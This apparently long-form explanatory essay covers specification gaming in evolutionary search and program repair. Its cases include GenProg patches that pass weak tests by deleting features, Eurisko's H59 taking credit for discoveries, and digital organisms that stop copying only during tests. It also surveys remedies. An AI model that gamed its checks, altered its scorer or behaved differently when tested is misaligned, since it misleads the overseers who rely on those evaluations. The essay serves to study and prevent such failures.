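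The 90 submissions can't show how often experiments go wrong, because nobody knows how many experiments they came from. Ninety surprises would be 9% of 1,000 experiments but only 0.09% of 100,000. The organisers describe the published accounts as a "greatest hits" collection. Some submissions described welcome surprises, and researchers who never noticed an exploit had nothing to send in. Lehman and colleagues say that evolution probably surprises experimenters most often by selecting for something other than what the experimenters intended, but that could be true even if experiments rarely go wrong.

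No first-hand account exists of the neural network that recognised the weather instead of tanks, and the story varies widely as a result. In the usual version, an army took its pictures with tanks on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions that differ on almost everything else. The events take place in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood. The network responds to clouds, shadows, trees or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed, and the army finds out within hours or during a disastrous demonstration.

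Branwen traces the story to a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a talk in Los Angeles. Fredkin recalled in 2013 that, about half a century earlier, the speaker had presented a network trained to detect tanks, and he had suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He didn't claim that anybody had confirmed this. The talk may have been about a tank detector for aerial photographs that Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall built at Philco-Ford in the early 1960s. A related report from 1962 describes a processing step that removed overall brightness from the pictures, so their system may not have been able to make this mistake. The army classified the final reports, which left little public evidence against the rumour.

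The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus helped spread the story in the early 1990s. An article he wrote with Stuart Dreyfus called it a "legend", but his book from the same year gives a similar version without that word. Branwen's reconstruction is partly guesswork, since nobody has proved that Fredkin heard Kanal or Randall speak. The lack of any witness to the failure is better established, and is the main reason to think it never happened.

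Ierymenko's story deserves more weight than the tank story because it has a named author, a date and a comment that readers can look up. Its short versions also agree, but mostly because one came from the other. The story deserves less weight than the account of the food-and-poison networks, whose experimenters found the cause and fixed it.

A confirmed case from ordinary machine learning makes the central idea of the disk story more believable. Thomas Dietterich's team trained a classifier to recognise 54 classes of insects. The specimens were kept in vials, in boxes sorted by class. Student workers photographed them in alcohol, one box at a time, and different bubbles formed on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the parts of each picture that influenced its answers showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Photographing one class at a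 time had made the bubbles indicate the class, just as saving files one class at a time could make their positions on a disk indicate it. Dietterich concluded that experimenters should always randomise, even when they don't know what they are controlling for.

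## What happens when the fitness function is a set of software tests?

Automated program repair provides much better evidence than the story of the classifier that read its answers from a disk, which rests on one online comment. Researchers in the field published the evolved programs and the tests that scored them, so others could count how many of the programs that passed were wrong. A repair tool starts with a program that fails at least one of a set of tests, and searches for an edit that makes it pass them all.

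The best-known tool of this kind is GenProg, which Westley Weimer, ThanhVu Nguyen, Claire Le Goues and Stephanie Forrest introduced in 2009. It uses genetic programming to search for a correct program, but its fitness function only counts passed tests.

### How GenProg searches for a repair

GenProg works on ordinary programs in the language C, in five steps:

1. It runs the tests and records which parts of the program are active during the failing ones. These are the parts it will edit.
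2. It creates a population of variants by making random edits. An edit can delete a piece of code or copy one from elsewhere in the same program.
3. It compiles each variant, runs the tests on it and adds up a weighted count of passes.
4. It copies and recombines the better variants, makes more random edits, and repeats the cycle until a variant passes every test or time runs out.
5. It removes any edits that the successful variant can do without.

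GenProg builds its repairs only from code already in the program. Its designers assumed that programs repeat the same steps, so a step written incorrectly in one place is probably written correctly somewhere else.

### Checks that a broken program can pass

*Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a conference talk, lists several "repairs" that passed the tests but were useless. An early example involved nullhttpd, a small web server that attackers could take over by sending a malicious POST request, the type that browsers use to submit forms. GenProg had five tests of normal behaviour, such as fetching the home page, but none used POST, so it closed the security hole by removing POST altogether. When the team added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

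The table compares the check in each of Weimer's main cases with the one the experimenters presumably meant.

| Evolved program | Check as coded | Check that was meant |
|---|---|---|
| Web server without POST | Five normal requests work and the attack fails | The same, and normal POST requests work too |
| Sorting program that returns an empty list | No item in the output is out of order | The same, and the output contains exactly the items in the input |
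| Program that deletes the target file | The output doesn't differ from the file on disk | The output matches the right answer, which the program can't alter |
| Program that sleeps forever | Processor time stays below a limit | The program finishes within a limit on elapsed time |
| Language interpreter that crashes | Part of a status number is zero | The test script finished and every test passed |

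The sorting case comes from MIT Lincoln Laboratory's evaluation of GenProg. An empty list passes the test because it has no items out of order. Checking the output's length as well would not be enough, since a program could print the first number repeatedly.

The case of the deleted target file comes from a 2010 project in which Eric Schulte, Forrest and Weimer evolved assembly code, which is close to what the processor runs. Lehman and colleagues, who include all three, report that many programs suddenly got perfect scores although they were plainly still broken. One program had deleted the target files when it ran, and the scoring code then gave full marks to it and all its peers. Weimer added in a talk that the program printed nothing, so the scoring code may have found neither an output nor a target file to compare.

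Once every candidate has a perfect score, selection can't favour the program that deleted the files, but it also can't separate good repairs from bad ones. A search that stops at the first perfect score will return a broken program.

Sleeping kept a program under the processor time limit, but neither account explains how the program earned a good score. A program that never answers should fail any test that needs an answer. If something eventually stopped the program, it could pass a test that only checks that no error message appears, a kind of test Weimer warned about.

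Other variants shut down the program that had started them, or used so much memory that the operating system sometimes killed GenProg itself. Some sent so many emails that Amazon, whose computers ran the experiments, warned the team about spam. Nothing in Weimer's account suggests that this behaviour raised a score, so it is better described as a side effect of running random edits on a computer with too few restrictions.

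The crashing interpreter is the best documented case, because Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, printed the faulty lines. GenProg was repairing the program that runs scripts in the language PHP. When a program ends on a Unix system, the system reports a status number. Its upper eight bits hold the program's own exit code, which is 0 for success, and its lower bits show whether the system had to kill the program. GenProg's test harness, the code that runs the tests and collects the results, shifted the number right by eight places and accepted the patch if the result was zero:

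status >> 8 == 0

An ordinary failure with exit code 1 gives a status of 256, which the shift turns into 1, so the harness rejected it. But a crash from an illegal memory access can give a status of 11, which the shift turns into 0, so the harness accepted it. A patch that made PHP crash on every test therefore counted as a repair. Weimer had disclosed this flaw in the 2013 talk, two years before Qi and colleagues published the code.

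Weimer suggested asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes could pass each test. An empty program could pass the sorting test, and a program that always crashes could pass the PHP harness.

### How many accepted repairs were correct?

*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each. Qi and colleagues downloaded those patches and the patches from two related tools: RSRepair, which replaces evolution with random search, and AE, which searches in a fixed order. They ran the patched programs on the original tests and compared the outputs with the correct ones. They then examined each patch that passed to see whether it removed the fault.

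They also built a fourth tool, Kali, which can only remove functionality. It deletes a statement, makes a function return early, or forces a condition to be always true or always false.

| Tool | Bugs attempted | Bugs reported fixed | Bugs with a patch that really passed the tests | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
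| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

GenProg often produced several patches for one bug. Of its 414 reported patches, 110 passed the tests and 5 were correct.

Most of the 414 patches failed because of faulty checking. For example, 73 of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, an image library, checked only that the program ended without reporting an error. GenProg produced 155 patches for libtiff, and 137 of them gave wrong output on the tests they had supposedly passed.

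The 110 patches that really passed were mostly wrong because the tests covered too little. All but six were equivalent to a single deletion or an early exit. Typically, one test triggered a fault in a feature that no other test used, so a patch could pass by removing the feature, as with POST. One patch deleted a safety check in libtiff and reopened a security hole that could let attackers run their own code. Another left the compression program gzip unable to decompress normal files.

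Kali did at least as well as the other tools with a much simpler search. For each bug it patched, the search space contained between 737 and 1,699 candidate patches. On this benchmark, evolution apparently found little that a systematic search through deletions would have missed.

Qi and colleagues were promoting a rival approach, but their verdicts are easy to check because they supply a test that exposes the fault in each patch they call wrong. They also judged that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what the software did rather than faults, so neither 55 nor 2 out of 105 is an accurate success rate for repairing bugs.

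### Better tests did not always produce better repairs

Adding a test led to a good repair of the web server, and Lehman and colleagues say that in all the cases they describe, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to working programs. Qi and colleagues tried the same remedy on a larger scale. They corrected the checking, added tests that exposed the faults in the bad patches, and reran GenProg on the bugs for which it had produced bad patches. It found 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests to rule these out, GenProg produced no patches.

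One likely reason is that GenProg's edits often couldn't produce a correct repair. A later tool, SPR, searched a wider range of edits that included correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs. GenProg's edits could produce only three of those patches.

The score also gave the search little guidance. For most of the bugs, only one test failed at the start. With 50 tests, for example, the faulty program would already pass 49, and so, usually, would a half-finished repair. Qi and colleagues argue that evolution can easily become random search under these conditions. RSRepair's designers had reported that random search found patches in fewer trials than GenProg.

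*Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reached a similar result with automatically generated tests on 224 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. The extra tests could change which patch a tool produced, but they were not effective at turning wrong patches into correct ones. Stricter tests can rule out an exploit, but they don't help the search find a correct patch if it is unable to build one.

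### Scoring repairs on tests the search never used

Qi and colleagues had to judge the correctness of each patch individually. Held-out tests are less thorough but can check thousands of patches. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues used held-out tests to check patches for 998 faulty versions of six small programs. Students had written these versions for an introductory course at the University of California, Davis. The instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long.

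Each assignment had two independent sets of six to ten tests. The instructor wrote the first set from the assignment's requirements. A program called Klee generated most of the second set by analysing a correct solution and finding inputs that would exercise every branch. Smith's team let the repair tools use one set and scored the results on the other.

The main experiment used the 778 programs that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others. The team gave the tools all of those tests or a random 25, 50 or 75% of them, and ran each tool 20 times per program at each percentage, for 62,240 attempts per tool. GenProg found a patch that passed every available test in 26% of its attempts, and did so at least once for 60% of the programs. Its patches passed a median of 75% of the held-out tests and an average of 69%. RSRepair, which appears in the paper under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair,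 had the same median and an average of 72%.

Patches passed more held-out tests when the tools had more tests to work with. Patching was riskiest for programs that were already nearly correct, because in those programs the tools were about as likely to break a held-out test as to fix one.

One student's program, for example, was supposed to return the median (the middle value) of three numbers. It worked except when the first number was the largest and the second was the smallest, in which case it returned nothing. Using the Klee tests, GenProg produced a patch that removed one of the program's correct conditions and added a rule to return the third number if the second is smaller than the first.

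Only one of the six Klee tests triggers this rule. Its input is 2, 0, 1, and the third number happens to be the median, so the patched program passes. For 6, 2, 8, the program returns 8, although the median is 6. The student's faulty program correctly handled five of the six possible orderings of three different numbers, and the patched program handles four.

With a different random seed, GenProg made a much better patch, which returned the third number if none of the earlier conditions applied. The program with this patch is correct for every input. Smith and colleagues object that it still contains incorrect checks for equal numbers, but these do no harm, because if two of the three numbers are equal, that value is the median. Both patches passed all six Klee tests, so the score did not favor the correct one.

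Smith and colleagues tried two general remedies. Removing unnecessary edits made no measurable difference. Using the majority answer from at least three patches for the same program did not significantly improve GenProg's results either.

The students had worked under similar conditions to the tools, because each time they submitted a program, they learned how many of the instructor's tests it passed but not what the tests were. Their final versions also failed many of the held-out tests, and the difference between their results and GenProg's wasn't statistically significant. Passing the available tests without doing the task correctly is therefore not unique to evolutionary search. However, the students were beginners writing tiny programs, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional programmers.

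### What GenProg's authors say

GenProg's creators helped to expose these problems. Weimer's talk included several of the worst examples, and Le Goues co-wrote the study with held-out tests. Weimer summed up the difficulty in a formula:

repair quality = min(technique, test suite)

On this view, a better search can't make up for poor tests. In the reruns by Qi and colleagues, the search was too limited to succeed even with better tests.

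*The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), by Le Goues, Nguyen and their two original co-authors, defends some imperfect repairs, arguing that requiring a patch to match the developer's own fix is probably too strict. It describes a repair to OpenLDAP, a directory server, that removed a faulty loop and so limited certain numeric tags to values up to 127. The developer's fix kept the larger range, but OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, so the two versions behave identically in practice.

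Their second example is a web server with a security hole in PHP's function for replacing text. GenProg's patch closed the hole but also stopped the function from replacing single characters. When the team replayed 12,000 recorded PHP requests, the share whose results differed by even one byte was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They suggest that deleting a feature may be acceptable when a vulnerability is severe and nobody is available to fix it properly.

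These examples show that a patch can be useful without being fully correct. They aren't evidence against the count by Qi and colleagues, which the retrospective doesn't discuss. The web server result depends on the recorded traffic being typical, because a user who needed to replace single characters would notice the difference immediately.

Le Goues and colleagues report that tests are still the standard way to guide or judge automatic repairs, including those written by language models. Researchers now commonly add held-out tests, large numbers of random inputs, or a manual comparison with the developer's fix. The retrospective also cites a 2024 study of people using repair tools. Correct suggestions greatly improved their chances of fixing a bug, while incorrect suggestions that passed the tests reduced those chances by a smaller amount. The retrospective gives no new figure for how often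 accepted patches are wrong. The 2015 rates are for GenProg and its contemporaries, so they don't show how often today's tools fail.

### Eurisko and the heuristic that took credit

The empty list passed a sorting test that was working exactly as written, whereas the program that deleted the target files changed the test itself. Eurisko, a much earlier program that looked for new ideas in mathematics, chip design and games, had the same kind of access to its own scoring. The Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat described it in 1983 in *A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts*.

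Eurisko stored every concept as a record with named entries. One entry, Worth, was a number from 0 to 1,000 reflecting how useful the concept had been. In a space-battle game, for example, the Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 because simulated battles showed that ships could easily carry enough armour to stop them. The journalist George Johnson described this process as natural selection. Unlike a standard evolutionary search, Eurisko mostly chose its variations with heuristics, or rules of thumb, instead of making them at random. But the heuristics were also concepts with a Worth. Eurisko could alter and combine them, and other things being equal it preferred those with a higher Worth.

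One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat's team was excited but couldn't see what it did so well. They monitored it and found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. In effect, the code rewarded every heuristic on the list, when it was meant to reward only those that had helped to make the discovery.

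Lenat's solution was to add a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. A stricter rule for awarding credit would not have been enough, because Eurisko's heuristics had full access to its code and could have changed that rule too. Lenat's account is first-hand, but he doesn't say how much code the meta-level covered or whether any heuristic later found a way around it.

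Eurisko also exploited weak rules without changing them. In the space-battle game, a hit on the crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat didn't regard this as a failure, because the goal was to win a tournament under the published rules. Eurisko's fleets won in 1981 and 1982.

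An experimenter can tell a weak test from an altered scorer by rescoring the program with a clean copy of the test that the program can't access. The program that returned an empty list would still pass the sorting test. The program that deleted the target files would fail once the files were restored, and H59 would lose most of its Worth if Eurisko recalculated it from a protected record of which heuristic led to each discovery.

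GenProg's PHP tests allowed both kinds of failure. The test script was itself written in PHP, and the harness ran it on the patched interpreter, so a patch could make the script report success even when a test had failed. Running the script on an unpatched interpreter would prevent that, but a crash would still have counted as a pass until somebody corrected the shifted status number. Likewise, Lenat's protected code could stop a heuristic from rewriting the list of discoverers, but it would not have affected the two spare crew members.

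## How are loopholes closed, and why do new ones appear?

Correcting the status number in GenProg's test harness closed one loophole, and protecting part of Eurisko's code closed another. Neither fix affected loopholes that nobody had found yet. Lehman describes a cycle that most people in the field know from experience. An experimenter writes an intuitive fitness function, the search produces something useless that makes sense only in hindsight, and the experimenter changes the function to exclude it. The next search may find a different exploit, which needs another patch.

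New exploits appear because a patch usually removes only the behaviour that prompted it, and that behaviour may have been hiding other exploits. A patch can also create a loophole. Krcah introduced a measure to exclude motionless towers, but it rewarded creatures for somersaulting without jumping.

The number of rounds of correction varies. Randomising the order of food and poison solved that problem at once, while the physicists looking for new forms of carbon gave up when their patched model produced a second impossible result. Nobody knows how many rounds are typical. Lehman points out that researchers often leave them out of their papers, because they happen before the final experiment and look like the experimenter's own mistakes. In a simulation, these rounds take only time and effort, but a robot that learns in a real office could do damage while its designer is still correcting the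 score.

### Organisms that stopped copying themselves during a test

Charles Ofria of Michigan State University needed three attempts to close a loophole in an experiment on how self-copying digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. An organism could do better by becoming less vulnerable to harmful mutations, or by performing certain tasks that made its code run faster, which let it copy itself sooner. Ofria wanted to study only the effect of robustness to mutations, so he tried to stop the copying rate from improving.

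Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria's system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and left the others in the population. Lehman and colleagues, including Ofria, report that copying rates stayed constant at first but later began to rise.

The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and organisms evolved to stop copying when they received them. These organisms passed the test and then copied quickly in the main population. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator, but no organism had to know that it was in a test. The system deleted mutants that copied quickly during the test, so any mutation that linked copying to the test inputs had a large advantage, though it would have been useless without the test.

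Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time.

Suppose an organism does a task with probability p in each run, and passes a test whenever it happens not to do the task. Its chance of passing k independent tests is

(1 − p)^k.

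| How often it does the task | Passes 1 test | Passes all of 5 tests | Passes all of 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Half the time | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| One time in ten | 90% | 59% | 35% |

Repeating the test would eliminate most organisms that do the task half the time, but many that do it rarely would survive, with a smaller gain in speed.

Copies without a new mutation also aren't tested. Suppose the task doubles an organism's speed, and an organism that does it half the time makes 1.5 copies on average for each copy a rival makes. If a fifth of all copies carry a mutation, and each mutant is tested once and passes half the time, the organism still leaves 1.5 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 1.35 surviving copies. With ten tests per mutant it leaves 1.20, which is still more than its rivals. Repeated testing works better at higher mutation rates, because more of the copies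 are tested.

Ofria's third attempt succeeded. The system tracked copying rates along each line of descent and deleted, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Organisms no longer benefited from behaving differently in a separate test, because the system now measured copying in the main population.

### Making accidents unreliable

Ofria matched his test to the conditions that mattered, but somebody who evolves a robot controller in simulation can't match the real world exactly. Controllers often perform much worse on the physical robot, a loss known as the reality gap. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, proposed a method that tolerates a crude simulator, as long as controllers can't rely on its inaccuracies. It has three steps:

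1. Choose the few interactions between robot and surroundings that the task requires, such as how the wheels respond to the motors, and model them.
2. Vary every other feature of the simulator at random from trial to trial, so widely that no controller can score well consistently by relying on it.
3. Vary the modelled interactions slightly as well, so that controllers can cope with errors in the model. Too much variation will prevent any good controller from evolving.

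The variation has to occur between trials. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and his colleagues added the same high level of noise to every trial. Controllers evolved to use the noise, and they failed on the real robot, where there was less of it.

Jakobi tested the method on a Khepera, a round robot less than 6 centimetres across. It had to drive down a corridor, pass a light on one side, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulator was about 300 lines of code and didn't contain a junction. When the simulated robot reached the end of one corridor, the program moved it into the middle of another, facing the wall. A real junction would have an opening behind the robot, but the simulated corridor had a solid wall there. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that part of the wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. He also varied the corridors' length,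 their width (from 13 to 23 centimetres), the robot's starting angle and the length of the lit section.

Each candidate's score was its average over ten trials. A run took about four hours, whereas the same trials on a real robot would have taken 17 months. Jakobi then loaded one evolved network onto the Khepera, and the robot turned the right way in all 60 trials. Twenty of these were in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulation.

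The other test used a robot that hung from an overhead frame and had to steer towards a white triangle rather than a white square, under disco lights. The simulator specified only that pixels showing the dark walls had a brightness from 0 to 13 and those showing the shapes had a brightness of 14 or 15. The pattern within those ranges changed from trial to trial. The evolved network succeeded in 195 of 200 trials with the real robot.

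Ellefsen's team used a specific form of this randomisation when they shuffled food and poison, and Thompson's plan to test each circuit on several chips applies the same principle to hardware. Randomising features works less well if a single trial can earn an enormous score. In Q*bert, a trick that failed in most games still produced the best average. Jakobi's tasks limited the score a robot could earn in one trial.

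The method also makes the search harder. Jakobi tried the triangle task with the type of network that an earlier team had used successfully on the real robot, but repeated runs failed to produce a reliable controller, and he had to switch to another type. He also acknowledged that the method prevents evolution from using helpful features that the designer never thought of, like those Thompson's circuit used.

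The main objection is that somebody still has to decide what to vary and by how much. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, accept that Jakobi had some success with a legged robot but argue that the method often takes many experiments and much fine-tuning, particularly for walking. Writing 25 years after Jakobi's paper, Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, agree that varied conditions are necessary for crossing the reality gap but state that the field still lacks methods for choosing suitable ranges of variation in a robot's starting state and sensor noise.

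### Checking the simulator against the robot

Mouret and colleagues used a few tests on the real robot to learn where the simulator was wrong. They studied a four-legged robot with eight motors, whose gait depended on two numbers. Fitness was the distance it walked in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in simulation but only 411 on the robot.

The team had only two numbers to vary, so they could map the whole range of gaits with 5,500 tests in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. Some of the gaits that did best in simulation did very poorly on the robot, mainly because the simulator handled slipping feet badly. But many others covered more than 900 millimetres in both. The search therefore needed a way to stay within the part of the range where the simulator was accurate.

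Their solution gave each candidate two scores: the distance it travelled in simulation, and a prediction of how closely its simulated path would match its path on the real robot. The prediction was based on the simulated distance, the average height of the robot's body and its final direction. The computer learned to make this prediction from tests on the real robot. Every 20 generations, the team tested the candidate that differed most from the others and updated the prediction. At the end, they chose the gait with the greatest simulated distance among those whose predicted match was good enough.

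Evolving a population of 40 over 200 generations requires about 8,000 evaluations, which would take 22 hours of walking on the real robot. This method needed only about ten real tests. Its gaits performed similarly in simulation and reality, and the robot walked farther with them than with gaits from any of the comparison methods. Those methods included evolving gaits directly on the robot, using 20 real tests, and evolving them in simulation and then adjusting them on the robot.

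The gaits still fell short of the best possible, which would have covered about 1,500 millimetres. The problem was also easy, with two numbers to adjust and many good solutions, although the team reports similar results on a task based on Jakobi's T-maze. The search can also exploit the predicted match, since a gait may score well on it and still fail on the robot. Repeated tests on the robot reduce this risk but can't eliminate it, because the team tested only about one candidate in 800.

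### Sandboxes, penalties, extra objectives and human judges

Experimenters also use safeguards that don't require a robot. A sandbox restricts what a program can read, change or run. A penalty subtracts points for a known fault. A search with several objectives keeps a separate score for each instead of adding them up. In human inspection, a person examines the result and judges it.

| Safeguard | Exploits it can stop | Exploits it leaves | Cost |
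|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Deleting the target files, altering the scoring code | Passing a weak test, such as returning an empty list | No extra evaluations, but each may take longer |
| Penalty | A fault the experimenter already knows about | Faults nobody has listed | No extra evaluations, but another quantity to measure |
| Several objectives | Doing well on one score by sacrificing another | Any trick that raises all the scores | Often a larger population |
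| Human inspection | Results that look absurd to an expert | Faults that aren't visible | One look at each winner, or thousands if people judge every candidate |

A penalty must be large enough to outweigh the advantage gained from the loophole. Suppose an ordinary lens system scores 1 and Gagné's evolved one, with its 20-metre lens, scores 2. With a penalty of 0.01 per metre, the thick design still wins with 1.8. The penalty has to exceed 0.05 per metre to change the result. A strict limit on thickness avoids this calculation, but someone must first realise that thickness needs a limit.

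Lehman considers it unrealistic to list every possible fault in advance, and mentions two more general approaches from machine learning. One penalises any change a robot makes to its surroundings. The other stops improving a score once it is good enough, on the theory that extreme optimisation causes many side effects.

Keeping objectives separate avoids having to choose weights. The search typically keeps a candidate unless another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* reports that this approach produces more varied behaviour and can stop a search from settling too early on a mediocre solution. But selection weakens as objectives are added, because more candidates are unbeaten. Among 100 random candidates with unrelated scores, one is unbeaten on a single objective, while on average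 about 5 are unbeaten with two objectives, about 14 with three, and about 28 with four.

People can spot faults that nobody thought to measure. An expert rejected Schoenauer's rock layouts immediately, and Krcah discovered the somersaults by watching his creatures. Lehman also recommends letting people choose which candidates to breed during the search, but warns that they find this monotonous and tiring. Jakobi's T-maze run produced about 100,000 candidates. Watching each for one 15-second trial would take 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks.

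Several people can share the work of judging results, or each can take a quicker look, but a quick look is easier to exploit. In Lehman's example, a cleaning robot scored by a brief glance at the room might hide the mess under a rug.

### What reward design costs

Every patch, penalty and extra objective also adds some of the designer's prior knowledge of the solution to the fitness function. In *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008) surveyed the field, focusing on work with real robots, and sorted fitness functions into seven classes by how much of this knowledge they contain.

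| Class | Prior knowledge | What earns points | Example of what researchers evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | Matching known correct outputs | Copying a trainer's behaviour |
| Behavioural | High | Acting in a certain way, such as turning when a front sensor responds | Driving without hitting obstacles |
| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | A simple skill first, then harder ones | Steering towards a triangle and not a square |
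| Tailored | Moderate | Partial success, often combined with certain actions | Walking on two legs, visiting three places in order |
| Environmental incremental | Moderate | The same result in increasingly difficult surroundings | Picking up a peg and carrying it out of an arena, in simulation |
| Competitive | Very low to moderate | Doing well against other evolving robots | Pursuit and escape, team searches in a maze |
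| Aggregate | Very low | Only the final result | Walking, pushing a ball |

An aggregate function can be very short. One team scored a ball-pushing robot by how far the ball moved. A tailored function for pushing an object to a goal gave points for reaching the goal, using few moves, making few turns, moving the object at all and seeing the goal. It deducted points for turning away from the goal. The researchers also had to choose weights and limits for these terms. As Nelson and colleagues summarise the formula, a robot that never moved would get full marks for using few moves and few turns. The search still produced successful controllers.

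Even a simple patch can move a fitness function into a class that contains more knowledge. One team scored robots by the distance they travelled, but let them settle before measuring, so that they earned nothing by falling over. Sims had solved the same problem in a similar way. Nelson and colleagues note that this precaution technically makes the fitness function tailored instead of aggregate.

Building more knowledge of the solution into the fitness function didn't clearly lead to more complex behaviour. The most advanced robots in the survey combined three or four basic skills. Some needed very complicated fitness functions, but others evolved with functions that contained little knowledge of the solution. Aggregate functions worked for many simple tasks. Sony's robot dog was 20% faster with gaits evolved this way than with the best hand-tuned settings, although a winged robot never managed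 to lift its own weight.

These comparisons are rough because the experiments used different robots and tasks, and researchers rarely publish failed attempts. One team tried four fitness functions on the same box-pushing task, and all four produced reasonably competent controllers. Nelson and colleagues conclude that fitness functions, more than the speed of the search, limited what the field could evolve.

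### Training in stages

Aggregate functions contain little human knowledge, but on a hard task they may give the search nothing to select at the start, which is called the bootstrap problem. Suppose a robot must find a peg, pick it up and carry it out of an arena, and a random controller has a 1% chance of managing each step. Only one controller in a million will complete the task, so all the controllers in a population of 100 will probably score zero.

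Staged training starts with an easier version of the task. In the peg experiment, the score was always the time left when the robot finished, and only the starting position changed. For the first 100 generations, the robot began with the peg already in its gripper, so under the same assumption one random controller in 100 would succeed. For the next 400 generations, the peg lay directly in front of the gripper. For the last 100, the robot started at a random position. The best controllers could then do the whole task in simulation.

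In 1997, Faustino Gomez and Risto Miikkulainen applied the method to simulated predators chasing prey. They reported that it produced more effective and more general behaviour than evolving the predators on the full task from the start.

Changing the fitness function between stages is another option, but it gives the search a new score to exploit at each stage. The peg experiment avoided this by rewarding the real goal throughout. Its early stages still had incidental features, since a robot could do well by acting as if the peg were always in front of it. The random positions in the last stage removed that advantage.

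Another team switched scoring methods only when necessary. Its robots competed to find the other side's goal in a maze. If any controller in the population won a game, all of them gained points for wins and lost points for draws and defeats. If none won, the computer scored them by how far they had travelled, with penalties for getting stuck and for demanding more than the motors could deliver. After 450 generations, the best controllers could compete with hand-designed controllers for the same game.

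Staging still requires human knowledge, because the designer has to find a series of steps that leads to the solution. Nelson and colleagues warn that this may not be possible for difficult tasks, and that the chosen steps may keep the search from finding a different solution. The maze team compared training in increasingly difficult environments with training in a single environment and found no clear advantage for either.

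### Learned fitness functions

A computer can also learn a fitness function from examples. People judge some candidates, a model learns to predict their judgements, and the search uses the model to score the rest. Lehman suggests this as a way to use human judgement without exhausting the judges.

The search can then exploit the model's mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly approves one bad candidate in 1,000. A person who checks 50 random candidates will probably see no mistakes, but a search that tries 100,000 candidates, most of them bad, will find about 100. If some of these score higher than any good candidate, selection will favour them and their variations.

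Lehman describes an experiment that shows how easily a search can find such mistakes. In a single run, Anh Nguyen and colleagues evolved a varied set of images that an image-recognition network confidently misidentified. They were looking for these errors, but a search that used the network's confidence to judge whether a picture looked realistic could produce the same images.

One remedy is to keep collecting accurate judgements during the search, especially of the candidates that currently score highest, and to retrain the model on them. This takes more work, and the model may still be wrong about unchecked candidates.

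It may also help to have the model learn something easier than the whole score. Mouret and colleagues tried using a small number of real tests to predict how far their robot would walk. The resulting gaits were better than those evolved only in simulation, but not significantly better than those evolved directly on the robot. Their other method, predicting where the simulator was unreliable, did better. They argue that predicting distance means learning the physics of walking, whereas a simple rule, such as rejecting gaits with very rapid leg movements, can identify many of the gaits that a simulator gets wrong.

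## Why has evolution without hand-designed rewards not scaled?

A learned fitness function still depends on people, because somebody has to judge the examples. Some researchers have hoped that evolution could work with much less human input. They reasoned that natural evolution produced eyes and brains without anyone writing a fitness function, so a computer might also produce complex behaviour from a very simple reward, or from none, if it ran for long enough. The results have been modest. Stimpson (2011), in *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming*, observed that people had evolved sorting programs but never an operating system or a database. Simulated worlds that produce many novelties early on have tended to produce them more slowly later.

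People sometimes call such evolution "unsupervised", which can mean several things:

- A bare success signal gives a candidate 1 if it achieves the goal and 0 if it doesn't.
- A reward for novelty gives points for behaving unlike earlier candidates, whether or not the behaviour is useful.
- A world with no explicit fitness function lets organisms multiply if they survive and gather enough resources.

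There are three main explanations for the lack of progress. Simple goals may give a search too little guidance, scores may carry too little information to shape a large program, or the simulated worlds may be too poor to make complex behaviour worthwhile.

### When every candidate fails

When the reward records only whether a candidate succeeded, the computer copies candidates at random until one succeeds. This bootstrap problem grows quickly with the number of steps in a task. At the odds assumed for the robot and the peg, a search that tests 100 candidates per generation needs about 10,000 generations to find its first success. Adding two more steps to the task would raise that to about 100 million generations.

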